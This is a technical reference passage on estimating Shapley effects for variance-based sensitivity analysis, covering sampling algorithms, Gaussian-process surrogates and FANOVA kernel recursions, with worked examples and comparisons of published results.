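SAGE's precision limits the Shapley results. For linear functions, all six methods had nearly the same error in their estimated shares, between 0.044 and 0.047, although XGBoost's avoidable prediction error was 12% of the outcome's variance and the elastic net's was 1.4%. This suggests that most of the error in the shares came from SAGE's sampling, which used 128 evaluation points, and not from the fitted models. The study also gave SAGE the true conditional distribution of the inputs, which an analyst with real data would have to estimate.

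## Estimating Shapley effects by sampling

An analyst who can run a model but has no formula for c(A) must estimate Shapley effects by sampling. This requires estimating the explained variance for a given set of inputs and combining the estimates for many sets into d effects. Broto, Bachoc and Depecker (2018), in *Variance reduction for estimation of Shapley effects*, treat the two tasks separately, which makes the methods easier to compare because any solution to the first task can be used with any solution to the second.

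### The worth of one set

Song and colleagues use two nested loops to estimate the alternative worth, E[Var(f(X) | X_−A)], which gives the same Shapley effects as c(A). The outer loop draws values for the inputs outside A. For each outer draw, the inner loop draws the inputs in A several times, given the values outside A, and runs the model each time. The variance of those outputs estimates the conditional variance at that outer draw, and the average of these variances over the outer draws estimates the worth.

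For A = {3} in the example function f = 2X1 + X2 + X2X3 + X1X2X3, the outer loop fixes X1 and X2, and the inner loop redraws X3. The variance of the outputs is 4 if X1 = X2 = 1, and 0 if X1 = −1. The average variance over all outer draws is 2, which is the numerator of the total index of X3.

Three inner draws are enough. The variance of three outputs is a poor estimate at any single outer draw, but it is right on average if we divide the sum of squares by 2 rather than 3, so the errors average out over the outer loop. Three draws are too few, however, to estimate c(A) itself this way. Suppose we fix X3, average three outputs, and take the variance of these averages over many values of X3. The true c({3}) is 0, but averaging three outputs still leaves a third of the variance that remains once X3 is fixed, so the estimate would be near 7/3.

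Pick-and-freeze, the covariance method from the first section, avoids this problem. It uses pairs of points that share only their values in A, so it needs two runs per draw where the double loop needs three. It isn't necessarily more accurate for the same number of runs. For X1 + X2 with independent Gaussian inputs of variance 1, the product of a pair of outputs has variance 5, while the sample variance of three inner outputs has variance 1. With equal runs, pick-and-freeze therefore has 10/3 times the variance of the double loop. Broto and colleagues give 40/9, which also favors the double loop. In their larger test, a sum of ten correlated Gaussian inputs with 54,000 runs per estimate, the double loop was again more accurate.

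In that comparison, pick-and-freeze uses two new model runs per draw. Plischke and colleagues need only one new run per point for each set A, because they reuse the original outputs for every set. They first run the model on two blocks of points, then build a new block for each A by copying the columns in A from the second block into the first. They also replace random points with a quasi-Monte Carlo sequence, which spreads the points more evenly.

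### Combining the sets

The Shapley effect is an average over all d! orders of joining, so the obvious method is to go through every order. The empty set has a worth of zero, and the full set has a worth of Var f, which the analyst estimates from a separate sample of N_v runs. Each order therefore leaves d − 1 worths to estimate. With N_o outer draws and N_i inner draws for each, Iooss and Prieur give the cost of Song and colleagues' algorithm as

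N_i × N_o × d! × (d − 1) + N_v

model runs. For example, Plischke and colleagues ran it on the Ishigami function with a fourth, unused input, using N_i = 3, N_o = 64 and N_v = 1,024. There are 24 orders with three worths each, so the cost was 3 × 64 × 72 + 1,024 = 14,848 runs.

With ten inputs there are 3,628,800 orders, and even one outer draw per worth would take about 98 million model runs. The rest of the calculation is also slow. *Sensitivity indices for independent groups of variables* (2018) used exact values for all the worths instead of estimates and still needed more than ten minutes for ten inputs.

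Song and colleagues' practical version samples m orders at random, an approach that Castro, Gómez and Tejada proposed in 2009 for cooperative games in general. This reduces the number of model evaluations to N_i × N_o × m × (d − 1) + N_v. Each worth is used twice along an order, as the value after one input joins and before the next one does, which halves the work. The recommended settings are N_i = 3, N_o = 1 and m as large as computing time allows. A second outer draw would only improve the estimated worth of a set already visited, while a new order brings both new draws and new sets. Broto and colleagues prove that, for unbiased estimates, a single draw is the best choice for any fixed number of model evaluations.

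Each gain lies between 0 and Var f, so choosing m orders at random adds a standard error of at most 1/(2√m) to an effect, or 0.005 for 10,000 orders. Iooss and Prieur quote a looser bound of 1/√m from Song and colleagues. The error in the worths adds to this and can be much larger when the output has rare extreme values.

Going through orders is wasteful when d is small. At d = 10, the 10! orders pass through about 33 million intermediate sets, but only 1,022 of these are different, so the full algorithm would estimate each one about 32,000 times on average. Plischke and colleagues estimate the worth of every set once, convert the worths into variance components using the alternating sums from the first section, and divide each component equally among its members. They count d! × d steps for the full algorithm and 2^d for theirs, or 36,288,000 and 1,024 at d = 10.

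| Method, with 10 inputs | Worths to estimate | Model runs |
|---|---|---|
| All orders, N_i = 3 and N_o = 1 | 32,659,200 | about 98 million |
| 10,000 random orders, N_i = 3 and N_o = 1 | 90,000 | 270,000 |
| Every set once, 1,024 points per set | 1,022 | about 1 million |
| Every set once, 3 runs per set | 1,022 | 3,066 |

The table leaves out the runs for the total variance, and its rows differ in precision. The last row is the minimum and would give very noisy estimates of the effects.

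In the Ishigami test, the subset method used 15,360 runs, about as many as the exact-order algorithm, but its summed squared error was 0.0001, compared with 0.0035 for the exact-order algorithm. Part of the improvement comes from the evenly spread points, and part from the unused input, whose estimated effect is exactly zero because swapping its values never changes an output. With 15 inputs, the subset method took about 30 seconds. A version that went through all orders but looked up worths it had already computed completed less than 1% of its steps in that time. Plischke and colleagues put the limit at about 20 inputs, even for a model that takes almost no time to run, because each additional input doubles the number of sets.

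Estimating the variance components for every set of inputs also gives the Shapley-Owen interaction indices without more model runs. The order-based algorithms can't provide these indices. Plischke and colleagues computed them for a simulator of how fast a wildfire spreads. When wind speed and the moisture of dead fuel were independent, their interaction index was 0.03. With a rank correlation of −0.8 between them, it was about −0.21, so the two inputs had become largely redundant. The simulator's output ranges over several orders of magnitude, and even with 16,384 points per set, the first-order and total Sobol indices differed between two estimators, while the Shapley effects were steadier.

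Broto and colleagues also estimate the worth of each set once, but they give every set size the same total number of runs. With ten inputs, there are 252 sets of five and only 10 sets of one, and each small or large set has far more weight in the Shapley formula than a mid-sized one. With 54,000 runs, each set of one therefore gets 200 outer draws and each set of five gets 8. In their test, this was more accurate than random orders with the same number of runs. Each estimated worth contributes to all ten effects, whereas along a random order it contributes to two.

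### Goda's algorithm

For independent inputs there is a way to use random orders that needs only d + 1 runs for each. Goda (2020), in *A simple algorithm for global sensitivity analysis with Shapley effects*, draws two points x and y and a random order. The model runs once at x. The values of x then change to those of y one input at a time, in the chosen order, with a run after each change. The input that has just changed gets the credit

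½ [f(x) − f(new point)]² − ½ [f(x) − f(previous point)]²

With two inner draws, the double loop's variance estimate is half the squared difference between the two outputs, so each credit estimates a gain in the alternative worth.

Suppose one round for the example function, whose inputs are −1 or 1, draws x = (1, 1, −1), y = (−1, −1, 1) and the order X3, X1, X2. The output is 1 at x, then 5, −1 and −3 as the inputs switch to their values in y in that order. The half squared differences from the first output are 8, 2 and 8. Each input's credit is the change in this quantity when it switches, so X3 gets 8, X1 gets −6 and X2 gets 6. The credits sum to 8, which is ½ [f(x) − f(y)]² and an unbiased estimate of the variance. One round gives very little information about the true values, which are 5/6, 13/3 and 11/6 in the same order, but the average over N rounds converges to them. The spread of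 the credits across rounds gives a confidence interval without repeating the analysis.

Goda's algorithm uses the same points for both halves of a credit, so when an input hardly affects the output, the halves nearly cancel and the error is small. Song and colleagues' algorithm estimates the two worths from separate draws, so an unimportant input's effect has about as much error as an important one's. Goda tested both on a product function with ten inputs and 16,384 rounds, about 180,000 runs. Song and colleagues' algorithm gave the least important input a negative effect, and in repeated trials its summed squared error was about ten times Goda's. Goda's estimates can also be negative, particularly with few rounds. A slightly negative effect from either method is sampling error and should be read as zero.

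### Drawing correlated inputs

All of these methods redraw some inputs while holding others fixed. This is easy when the inputs are independent, because combining values from two valid points gives another valid draw. When the inputs are correlated, the redrawn values must come from their conditional distribution given the fixed ones. Otherwise combinations appear with the wrong frequencies, including impossible ones such as egg-bearing male turtles, and the estimates converge to the wrong numbers. For f = 2X1 + X2 with a correlation of 0.9, redrawing the inputs independently gives X1 a share of 0.80, the answer for uncorrelated inputs. The correct share is 0.53, and more runs won't reveal the mistake.

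With ten inputs there are 1,022 conditional distributions, one for each set of inputs an analyst might hold fixed. If the inputs are jointly Gaussian, each conditional distribution has a simple formula. For other known distributions, Plischke and colleagues generate each input from those before it in an ordering and a new independent random variable, and they repeat this for every ordering they need.

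Even when the input distribution is known, some shortcuts work only if the inputs are independent. Plischke and colleagues compute the effects from both squared differences and covariances, and the two agree for independent inputs. When they correlated X1 and X3 in the Ishigami function, the squared-difference estimates were wrong whenever the correlation was not zero. This happened because the new points had the intended values for the inputs in A, but their other inputs no longer matched those of the points used for the comparison. The covariance estimates still agreed with those from Song and colleagues' algorithm.

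Goda's algorithm can be adapted by drawing fresh conditional values at each step. It remains unbiased, but successive points are no longer close copies of each other, so the cancellation that made the method accurate may disappear. Goda left this question unresolved.

### Nearest neighbours

Often the input distribution is unknown and there is only a table of observed cases. Broto and colleagues then replace the conditional draws with nearby cases from the table. To estimate the alternative worth of A, they pick a case at random, find the three cases closest to it in the inputs outside A (counting the case itself), and take the variance of the three outputs. They repeat this for many cases and average the variances. One version uses only the recorded outputs. Another combines the first case's values for the inputs outside A with its neighbours' values for the inputs in A, and runs the model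 at these new points.

The weakness is that neighbours' supposedly fixed inputs do not match exactly, which accounts for part of the difference between their outputs. The mismatch grows with the number of inputs that have to match. Broto and colleagues prove that, under smoothness conditions, the error shrinks at least about as fast as N^(−1/(2k)), where N is the number of cases and k the number of inputs to match. Halving this bound takes four times as much data when k = 1 and about 262,000 (2^18) times as much when k = 9.

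In practice the error can be much smaller than the bound. In the test with ten Gaussian inputs, the summed squared error was 0.0059 with the true conditional distributions and 0.0074 with 10,000 observed cases and no new model runs. The typical error per effect was therefore about 0.024 and 0.027, respectively. But the function was a plain sum, which is about the easiest case with ten inputs.

Their real data were 1,041 measurements of ozone concentration with nine inputs, including weather, other pollutants and the ozone level predicted by a physical model. They estimated that the inputs explained 57% of the variance in measured ozone. The inputs of a black-box model should fully explain its output, so they fitted three surrogates (boosted trees, a random forest and a generalised linear model) and analysed those. All three gave similar effects, dominated by the predicted temperature and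 the predicted ozone level.

The surrogates' outputs are functions of the nine inputs, so the explained share should be 100%, but the estimates from neighbours were 90% to 93%. Broto and colleagues take these figures as a sign that the surrogates had not overfitted. The shortfall of 7% to 10% also shows how much the method misses on this dataset, since it arises because the neighbours' input values are close but not identical.

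### The Gaussian linear approximation

For a linear function of Gaussian inputs, Owen and Prieur's formula gives the effects from the coefficients and the covariance matrix, without sampling. In *Gaussian linear approximation for the estimation of the Shapley effects*, Broto, Bachoc and colleagues (2021) study when this formula is accurate enough for a nonlinear model. If the inputs vary only a little around their means, a smooth function is nearly linear over their range. They prove that the error in the effects shrinks in proportion to the input variances, provided the function has a non-zero slope at the mean and the correlations stay away from perfect.

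Their example is f = X1 + X2², with independent inputs of mean 0. At the mean, f has no slope in X2, so the approximation gives all the variance to X1. The true share of X2 is 0.02 if both standard deviations are 0.1, and 0.67 if both are 1. The function used throughout this reference has slopes of 2, 1 and 0 at zero, which give shares of 0.8, 0.2 and 0. The true shares are 0.62, 0.26 and 0.12 when the inputs have standard deviation 1, and 0.798, 0.201 and 0.001 when they have standard deviation 0.1. A pure interaction such as X1X2 with means of zero has no slope in either input there, so the method can't be used.

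The slopes can come from the model's derivatives, from runs one standard deviation to either side of each mean, or from a linear regression on a few dozen runs. The regression converged more slowly in their test. For a function of four inputs, the approximation took about 0.002 seconds, compared with 5 seconds for Song and colleagues' algorithm. In a second test, each of five inputs was the average of n measurements, so the inputs were only approximately Gaussian. At n = 100, the approximation already gave results similar to those of the nearest-neighbour method, with less scatter, and took 0.007 seconds compared with 11 seconds.

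The formula still sums over all sets of inputs, so the calculation is almost instant below 15 inputs but becomes difficult from about 25, unless the inputs fall into smaller groups that are independent of each other. Broto and colleagues give no numerical rule for how small the input uncertainty must be. A sensible precaution is to check how well the linear function predicts the output of a few extra model runs.

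### Noisy outputs

So far, running the model twice at the same point has given the same output. Horiguchi and Pratola (2023), in *Estimating Shapley Effects in Big-Data Emulation and Regression Settings*, tested what happens when it doesn't. They took five estimators, including Goda's, two of Plischke and colleagues' and Broto and colleagues' subset procedure, and applied them to a function from the same family as Sobol′'s product of eight factors:

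f = the product, over k = 1 to 5, of (|4X_k − 2| + a_k) / (1 + a_k), with a_k = (k − 1)/2

The inputs were independent and uniform between 0 and 1. With exact outputs, all five estimators came close to the true effects. Horiguchi and Pratola then added independent Gaussian noise to every output, and the estimators missed the true values even with far more observations.

More data can't help because the noise causes a bias, which follows from the definitions. Let the noise have variance σ². Every estimate of the alternative worth of a non-empty set then contains an extra σ², since the outputs would vary by that much even if all inputs stayed fixed. The empty set still has a worth of zero. The input that joins first therefore gains σ² too much, and the later gains are correct because the extra amounts cancel. Each input comes first in 1/d of the orders, so on average the estimate for input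 j tends to

(Var f × Sh_j + σ²/d) / (Var f + σ²)

The noise is split equally among the inputs, which moves all effects toward 1/d. Covariances between separate runs average the noise out, but the same bias returns if the analyst uses the variance of the noisy outputs as the value of the full set.

How large the bias is depends on the noise level, and here Horiguchi and Pratola's numbers do not fit together. They describe the noise as moderate, with a variance of 0.25 × 3.076 = 0.77, where 3.076 is meant to be the variance of f. But each factor has mean 1 and variance 1/(3(1 + a_k)²), and Goda gives the variance of such a product as

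Var f = the product, over all k, of [1 + 1/(3(1 + a_k)²)] − 1

The five factor variances are 0.333, 0.148, 0.083, 0.053 and 0.037, so Var f = 1.333 × 1.148 × 1.083 × 1.053 × 1.037 − 1 = 0.81. A noise variance of 0.77 is 95% of the signal's variance instead of 25%, and nearly half of the variance in the data is noise.

With that much noise, the bias formula changes the effect of X1 from 0.48 to 0.34 and that of X5 from 0.06 to 0.13. If the noise had really been a quarter of the signal, they would have changed to 0.43 and 0.09. The experiment shows a real failure, but the printed settings make it a much harsher test than the description suggests.

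An analyst who knows σ², or can estimate it by repeating runs at the same points, could subtract it from the worth of every non-empty set. Horiguchi and Pratola instead fit a surrogate to the noisy data and compute the effects of the fitted function, which has no noise of its own.

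## Estimation with Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. The analyst starts with a prior, updates it on the model runs, and gets a posterior that gives a prediction and its uncertainty at every input point. Engineers often call this method kriging. It suits simulators that are too slow to run more than a few hundred times, and it can account for noise in the outputs.

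### From the kernel to the posterior

The prior depends on a kernel k(x, x′), a formula for the covariance between the function's values at two points. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel:

k(x, x′) = exp(−θ1(x1 − x1′)² − … − θd(xd − xd′)²)

Nearby points have strongly correlated outputs, and θ_j controls how fast the correlation fades along input j. If θ_j = 0, the function doesn't vary with that input. Analysts usually set the θs by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the observed outputs most probable.

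Suppose we have n runs with outputs y, each with independent noise of variance σ². Let K be the n × n matrix of kernel values between the run points, and k(x) the column of kernel values between a new point x and the run points. With a prior mean of zero, as *ShaplEIG* (2026) sets out, the posterior is again a Gaussian process. Its mean and covariance are

m(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

C(x, x′) = k(x, x′) − k(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k(x′)

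The posterior mean is the prediction, a weighted sum of the observed outputs. The posterior covariance is the prior covariance minus the part explained by the observed runs. If there is no noise, the mean passes through every observed output.

The running example f = 2X1 + X2 + X2X3 + X1X2X3 can be worked by hand with a simpler kernel:

k(x, x′) = (1 + x1x1′)(1 + x2x2′)(1 + x3x3′)

A function drawn from this prior is a sum of a constant, the three inputs and all products of distinct inputs, with independent random coefficients of variance 1. Suppose the analyst runs the model once at each of the eight corners where every input is −1 or 1. The kernel is 8 between a corner and itself and 0 between different corners, so K = 8I. If the noise variance σ² is 1, then (K + σ²I)⁻¹ = I/9.

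Suppose also that the eight outputs happen to equal f exactly, although the analyst has to allow for noise. The posterior mean is then 8/9 of f, because the prior shrinks every coefficient toward zero. Each coefficient has a posterior standard deviation of 1/3, even those of the terms absent from f, which are X3, X1X2 and X1X3.

### The posterior mean or the posterior draws

We can compute the Shapley effects of the single function m, which gives one set of numbers, or draw many complete functions from this posterior and compute the effects of each, which gives a distribution.

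In the example, the posterior mean m is a multiple of f, so its effects are exactly those of f. If the noise variance were 100, the eight runs would give almost no information about f, and m would be only 7% of f. Its effects would still be the same, because dividing by the variance of m removes that factor. The effects of m therefore don't indicate how much the runs have reduced uncertainty about f.

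The draws do show it. The table gives each input's average credited variance over the draws, divided by the average output variance.

| Input | Posterior mean, either noise level | Draws, noise variance 1 | Draws, noise variance 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 0.619 | 0.584 | 0.335 |
| X2 | 0.262 | 0.271 | 0.333 |
| X3 | 0.119 | 0.145 | 0.332 |

The effects also differ between individual draws. With a noise variance of 1, the effect of X3 is 0.06 if the coefficients of X2X3 and X1X2X3 are moved down by one posterior standard deviation, and 0.18 if they are moved up by one. More sampling from m could make the confidence interval around 0.119 arbitrarily narrow, but it would not reduce this uncertainty.

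The averages over the draws also lean toward equal shares. Write a draw as m + e, where e is the draw's departure from the mean. Since e averages to zero at every point,

average of c(A) over draws = c(A) for m + average of c(A) for e

The last term is never negative, so on average every set of inputs explains at least as much variance in the draws as in m. An unused input gets some of this extra variance until the data rule it out.

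In *Calculations of Sobol indices for the Gaussian process metamodel*, Marrel, Iooss and colleagues (2008) compared first-order Sobol indices computed from the posterior mean with indices averaged over the draws, refitting the surrogate 100 times at each sample size. On a test function with five inputs, the averaged indices varied less between fits and were closer to the truth for the most important input. The advantage was greatest when Q², the fraction of output variance that a surrogate predicts at points it was not fitted to, was below 0.8. On the Ishigami function, the two approaches agreed once Q² exceeded 0.8.

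The draws also gave 90% intervals, which contained the true value about 90% of the time for large indices if Q² was at least 0.8. Marrel and colleagues consider the intervals useful down to a Q² of 0.6. The intervals failed at every sample size for indices close to zero, because the draws overestimate such indices. One remedy is to select the inputs first. For a simulator of strontium-90 moving through groundwater, with 20 uncertain parameters and 300 runs, Marrel and colleagues kept three inputs and got a Q² of 0.92. Boosted trees reached 0.83 on the same data, and the Sobol indices computed from the trees fell outside the Gaussian process's intervals.

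Iooss and Prieur estimated Shapley effects from the posterior mean alone. For the Ishigami function with X1 and X3 correlated, surrogates fitted to 50, 100 and 200 runs had Q² values of 0.78, 0.88 and 0.98. The estimates were accurate at a Q² of 0.98, but their accuracy fell quickly at lower values.

Iooss and Prieur then studied a simulation of the ultrasonic inspection of a weld, with 11 inputs, seven of them correlated grain orientations. The surrogate built from 500 runs had a Q² of 0.87. The estimated effects were above 20% for two orientations and below 3% for three elastic coefficients. Fixing those three coefficients at their means lowered the surrogate's output variance by 5.3%, close to their combined effect of about 6%. The 95% intervals were about 4 percentage points wide, but they cover only the error from sampling orderings of the inputs. Effects from 100 or 200 runs were already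 close to the final ones, although those surrogates had negative Q² and so predicted worse than a constant. Iooss and Prieur take this stability as a reason for confidence, but it could also come from the correlations, which reach 0.96 and bring the orientations' effects closer together whatever function the surrogate has learned.

### Separating surrogate error from sampling error

Benoumechiara and Elie-Dit-Cosaque estimate both errors at once, adapting a method that Le Gratiet and colleagues developed for Sobol indices in 2014. The steps are:

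1. Fit a Gaussian process to the n model runs.
2. Draw the input points that Song and colleagues' algorithm needs, using the true conditional distributions if the inputs are correlated. Draw them only once.
3. Draw a function from the posterior, evaluated jointly at all these points, and treat its values as model outputs. Compute the Shapley effects from them.
4. Resample the outputs with replacement and recompute the effects, B times in all. This is a bootstrap, and it resamples whole blocks of inner draws so that outputs sharing the same fixed inputs stay together.
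5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for N_H posterior draws.

This gives N_H × B estimates of each effect. The variation between posterior draws measures surrogate error, and the variation between bootstrap samples measures sampling error. Benoumechiara and Elie-Dit-Cosaque write the total variance as the sum of these two parts. Strictly, the total also includes an interaction term, because the sampling error can differ between posterior draws.

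They tested the method on a sum of three Gaussian inputs with standard deviations 1, 1 and 2 and a correlation of 0.7 between the last two. By the formula for linear functions, the true Shapley effects are 0.11, 0.36 and 0.53. They fitted the surrogate to only 10 runs, which gave a Q² of 0.90, and used 300 posterior draws. The estimates were more spread out than those from the true function, and most of the error came from the surrogate. From this, an analyst would know to add model runs rather than more sampling.

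The surrogate in this test reportedly uses a linear trend, and by the paper's own formulas such a surrogate recovers a linear function exactly from ten exact runs. Q² should therefore have been 1, with no surrogate error to separate. The surrogate was probably not fitted as described, so the test shows how the error separates but gives little indication of how much surrogate error to expect.

The Ishigami function test kept the inputs independent, since exact effects are not available for the correlated case. A surrogate fitted to 200 runs of the function had a Q² of 0.98. Its estimates had a smaller spread than those computed directly from 4,600 runs, because the surrogate could be evaluated 26,600 times per posterior draw.

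The resulting intervals assume that the kernel and its parameters are right, because the method fixes these at their estimates. A bootstrap also doesn't detect bias. When Benoumechiara and Elie-Dit-Cosaque sampled the same linear function directly with a correlation of 0.9, the intervals for the total Sobol indices became less reliable as the sample grew. They found a slight bias in the estimates that seemed to increase with the correlation, but they didn't determine its cause.

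The method also becomes computationally demanding as the number of sampled points grows, because drawing from the posterior requires the covariance between every pair of points. For 26,600 points, the covariance matrix has about 700 million entries. For ten inputs and 10,000 random orders, it would have 73 billion.

### Closed forms

With some kernels and input distributions, an analyst can calculate the explained variance of a Gaussian process without sampling any points. Marrel and colleagues credit the formulas for the posterior mean to Chen and colleagues, and those for the whole process to Oakley and O'Hagan. The formulas are simple if the inputs are independent and the kernel is a product of one-dimensional kernels, as the squared exponential is. Ignoring any trend, the posterior mean is then

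m(x) = the sum, over all runs i, of α_i × k_1(x_1, x_1^(i)) × … × k_d(x_d, x_d^(i))

where x^(i) is the input point of run i and α = (K + σ²I)⁻¹y. To find the best guess from the inputs in A, we average each term over the other inputs. Independence lets us average each factor separately, so a d-dimensional integral becomes a product of one-dimensional ones. For the squared exponential kernel with θ = 1/2 and an input with a standard normal distribution, the average is

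E[k_j(X_j, x′)] = (1/√2) exp(−x′²/4)

For other combinations, the integrals may have to be computed numerically, but the error is easy to control in one or two dimensions. Marrel and colleagues use a trend that is linear in the inputs, which keeps the integrals simple. Horiguchi and Pratola list the Gaussian (squared exponential), Bohman and cubic correlation functions, combined with a polynomial trend, as having closed-form Sobol indices.

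When inputs are correlated, the average must use the distribution of the unknown inputs given the known ones, so the factors no longer separate. The multidimensional integrals still have an exact solution when the kernel is squared exponential and the inputs are jointly Gaussian.

Closed forms make each c(A) exact, but Shapley effects require c(A) for all 2^d sets. With 30 inputs, this is about a billion sets.

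### Building the components into the kernel

In *Exact Shapley Attributions in Quadratic-time for FANOVA Gaussian Processes*, Mohammadi, Muandet and colleagues (2025) use a Gaussian process whose kernel already contains the functional ANOVA decomposition, so they don't have to go through the sets of inputs one at a time. The fitted function is the sum of component functions f_S, one for each set of inputs S.

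An ordinary additive kernel is not enough for this. As Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Effect Decomposition of Functional-Output Computer Experiments via Orthogonal Additive Gaussian Processes*, point out, we could add a constant to one component and subtract it from another without changing the sum, so the components would not be unique. Durrande and colleagues solved this in 2011 by changing each one-dimensional kernel:

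k̃(x, x′) = k(x, x′) − [E k(x, S) × E k(x′, S)] / E k(S, T)

S and T are independent draws from the input's distribution. The average of k̃(x, x′) over x is zero, so every function drawn from the constrained prior also averages to zero.

For example, functions drawn from the kernel 1 + xx′ are straight lines a + bx. If the input has mean μ and variance 1, the constrained kernel is (x − μ)(x′ − μ)/(1 + μ²). Its draws are multiples of x − μ, so they average to zero over the input distribution.

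The kernel for a set of inputs is the product of their constrained kernels, multiplied by a scale s_q that depends only on the number of inputs q. The full kernel is the sum over all sets. With independent inputs, the components are uncorrelated, as in the functional ANOVA. The posterior mean of the component for S is

f_S(x) = s_|S| × the sum, over all runs i, of α_i × the product of k̃_j(x_j, x_j^(i)) over the inputs j in S

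The variance of this function is the variance component V_S:

V_S = s_|S|² × αᵀ L_S α

L_S is the elementwise product of the matrices L_j for the inputs in S. The entry of L_j for runs a and b is the average of k̃_j(X_j, x_j^(a)) × k̃_j(X_j, x_j^(b)) over the distribution of X_j. For independent inputs, each V_S is split equally among the inputs in S, so the Shapley effect of an input is the sum of V_S/|S| over the sets that contain it, divided by the variance.

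Each input still belongs to 2^(d−1) sets. But the weights and scales depend only on the size of a set, so we need only the total for each size, which the recursion computes.

### The recursion on the g-function

Sobol′'s g-function is the function from the noise experiment in the previous section, a product of five factors with one independent input each. Each factor has mean 1, so the variance component of a set is the product of its members' factor variances V_k. The five values are 0.3333, 0.1481, 0.0833, 0.0533 and 0.0370, and the total variance is 0.8116. (The first-order index that Marrel and colleagues print for this function is wrong: the denominator should be the product of the 1 + V_k, minus 1.)

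Let e_r be the sum of all products of r different values among V_2 to V_5, with e_0 = 1. These sums are called elementary symmetric polynomials. The sets of size r + 1 that contain X1 have a combined variance of V_1 × e_r, so

Var f × Sh_1 = V_1 × (e_0 + e_1/2 + e_2/3 + e_3/4 + e_4/5)

Newton's identities give each e_r from the earlier ones and the power sums p_s, where p_s is the sum of the s-th powers of the values:

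e_r = (1/r) × (e_{r−1}p_1 − e_{r−2}p_2 + e_{r−3}p_3 − …)

Here p_1 = 0.3219 and p_2 = 0.0331, so e_1 = 0.3219 and e_2 = (0.3219² − 0.0331)/2 = 0.0352. When there are many inputs, the recursion's alternating signs can cause large rounding errors because it subtracts nearly equal numbers. Mohammadi and colleagues therefore implement a stable alternative that adds one value V at a time and replaces each e_r with e_r + V × e_{r−1}, starting from the highest r.

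| Value added | e_0 | e_1 | e_2 | e_3 | e_4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V_2 = 0.1481 | 1 | 0.1481 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| V_3 = 0.0833 | 1 | 0.2315 | 0.0123 | 0 | 0 |
| V_4 = 0.0533 | 1 | 0.2848 | 0.0247 | 0.0007 | 0 |
| V_5 = 0.0370 | 1 | 0.3219 | 0.0352 | 0.0016 | 0.00002 |

The last row gives 0.3333 × (1 + 0.1609 + 0.0117 + 0.0004 + 0.000005) = 0.3910. Dividing by 0.8116 gives a Shapley effect of 0.482 for X1. The same calculation gives the exact effects of the other inputs.

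| Input | First-order index | Shapley effect | Total index |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 0.411 | 0.482 | 0.558 |
| X2 | 0.183 | 0.233 | 0.288 |
| X3 | 0.103 | 0.135 | 0.172 |
| X4 | 0.066 | 0.088 | 0.113 |
| X5 | 0.046 | 0.062 | 0.080 |

The recursion saves little computation with five inputs, where only 16 sets contain X1. With 20 inputs, 524,288 sets contain X1, but the recursion needs only 190 multiplications.

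For a fitted Gaussian process, the matrices L_j replace the numbers V_j, and products of these matrices are elementwise. The scales enter through the sum s_1² e_0 + s_2² e_1/2 + ⋯. Multiplying this sum by L_i, then by αᵀ on the left and α on the right, gives input i's share of the variance.

The "quadratic time" in the paper's title refers to the computing time for one input. Mohammadi and colleagues run a separate recursion for each input, so the time for all d inputs grows as d³ if the model includes every order of interaction. In their experiments they allow interactions of at most five inputs, so the recursion can stop early and the total time grows as d². The effects are exact for the fitted function, which may differ from the model that generated the data.

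### Timings and tests

Mohammadi and colleagues present two algorithms, a local one that explains single predictions and a global one that divides variance among the inputs. They timed only the local algorithm. On simulated datasets with 500 samples and 12 inputs, it took 0.33 seconds, while direct summation over subsets of inputs took 1.35 seconds. With 22 inputs, it took 0.62 seconds and direct summation took over 2,600. With 25 inputs, direct summation didn't finish within five hours, while the local algorithm handled 100 inputs in a few seconds. It was also faster than the other explanation methods they tried on six real datasets. The global algorithm should scale similarly with the number of inputs, but each of its steps works on n × n matrices instead of columns of length n.

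The algorithms also handle uncertainty differently. The local algorithm gives a mean and a variance for each input's contribution to a prediction. For one building in a dataset on energy efficiency, two inputs had similar mean contributions, but one contribution was far more uncertain. The global algorithm computes only the variance of the posterior mean, so it gives a single value for each effect and no interval. The same recursion would also give the average over posterior draws, because the extra terms are products over the inputs too, but Mohammadi and colleagues don't compute it.

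They tested the global algorithm on feature selection, not on the accuracy of its effects. In simulations with 20 independent Gaussian inputs, two to four of them active, it ranked the active inputs higher than first-order Sobol indices and five other methods did. On nine real datasets, they kept the top 20% of inputs from each method and trained a random forest on them. On the sonar dataset, the forest's accuracy was 0.95 with the inputs chosen by Shapley effects and 0.76 with those chosen by first-order indices, which supports counting interactions when choosing inputs. Shapley effects had a much smaller advantage over a plain tree ensemble, with identical scores on six of the nine datasets and better scores on three.

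### When the inputs are correlated

The constrained kernel makes each component average to zero over one input at a time. The components of different sets of inputs are uncorrelated only if the inputs are independent. Mohammadi and colleagues transform the inputs to a standard normal distribution, which gives the constrained kernel an exact formula, but transforming each input separately doesn't remove the dependence between them. Tan and colleagues use the training data instead of an assumed distribution, but their statement of the functional ANOVA also assumes independent inputs.

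The example in the previous section was f = 2X1 + X2, with a correlation of 0.9 between the inputs. A surrogate that has learned f perfectly has the components 2X1 and X2, with variances of 4 and 1. The algorithm therefore gives shares of 0.80 and 0.20, the same wrong answer as redrawing the inputs independently. The correct Shapley effects are 0.53 and 0.47.

For f = X1 with an unused input X2, the algorithm assigns zero to X2, whatever its correlation r with X1. Someone who wants to know which inputs the formula uses may prefer this to X2's Shapley effect, which is 0.405 at r = 0.9. But if X2 were an exact copy of X1, the data could not determine which of them f uses. With the same prior for both, the posterior mean would divide the slope equally between them, and the algorithm would assign each a variance of about 0.25, while the output variance is 1.

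A Gaussian process can still serve as the surrogate when the inputs are correlated, since it models the function and not the input distribution. The analyst then has to account for the correlation by evaluating the posterior draws at points from the conditional distributions, as Benoumechiara and Elie-Dit-Cosaque do, which gives up the speed of the recursion. The training runs also need to cover the region where the correlated inputs fall. A design made for independent inputs, like the one in their correlated test, places many runs at combinations that rarely occur.

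## Estimation with Bayesian tree ensembles

Fitting a Gaussian process to n runs requires factorising an n × n matrix, and the work grows as n³. Bayesian additive regression trees (BART), which Hugh Chipman, Edward George and Robert McCulloch published in 2010, avoid this step. Like a Gaussian process, BART gives posterior draws, but each draw is a step function, so an analyst can calculate its explained variances exactly if the inputs are independent.

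### A sum of small trees

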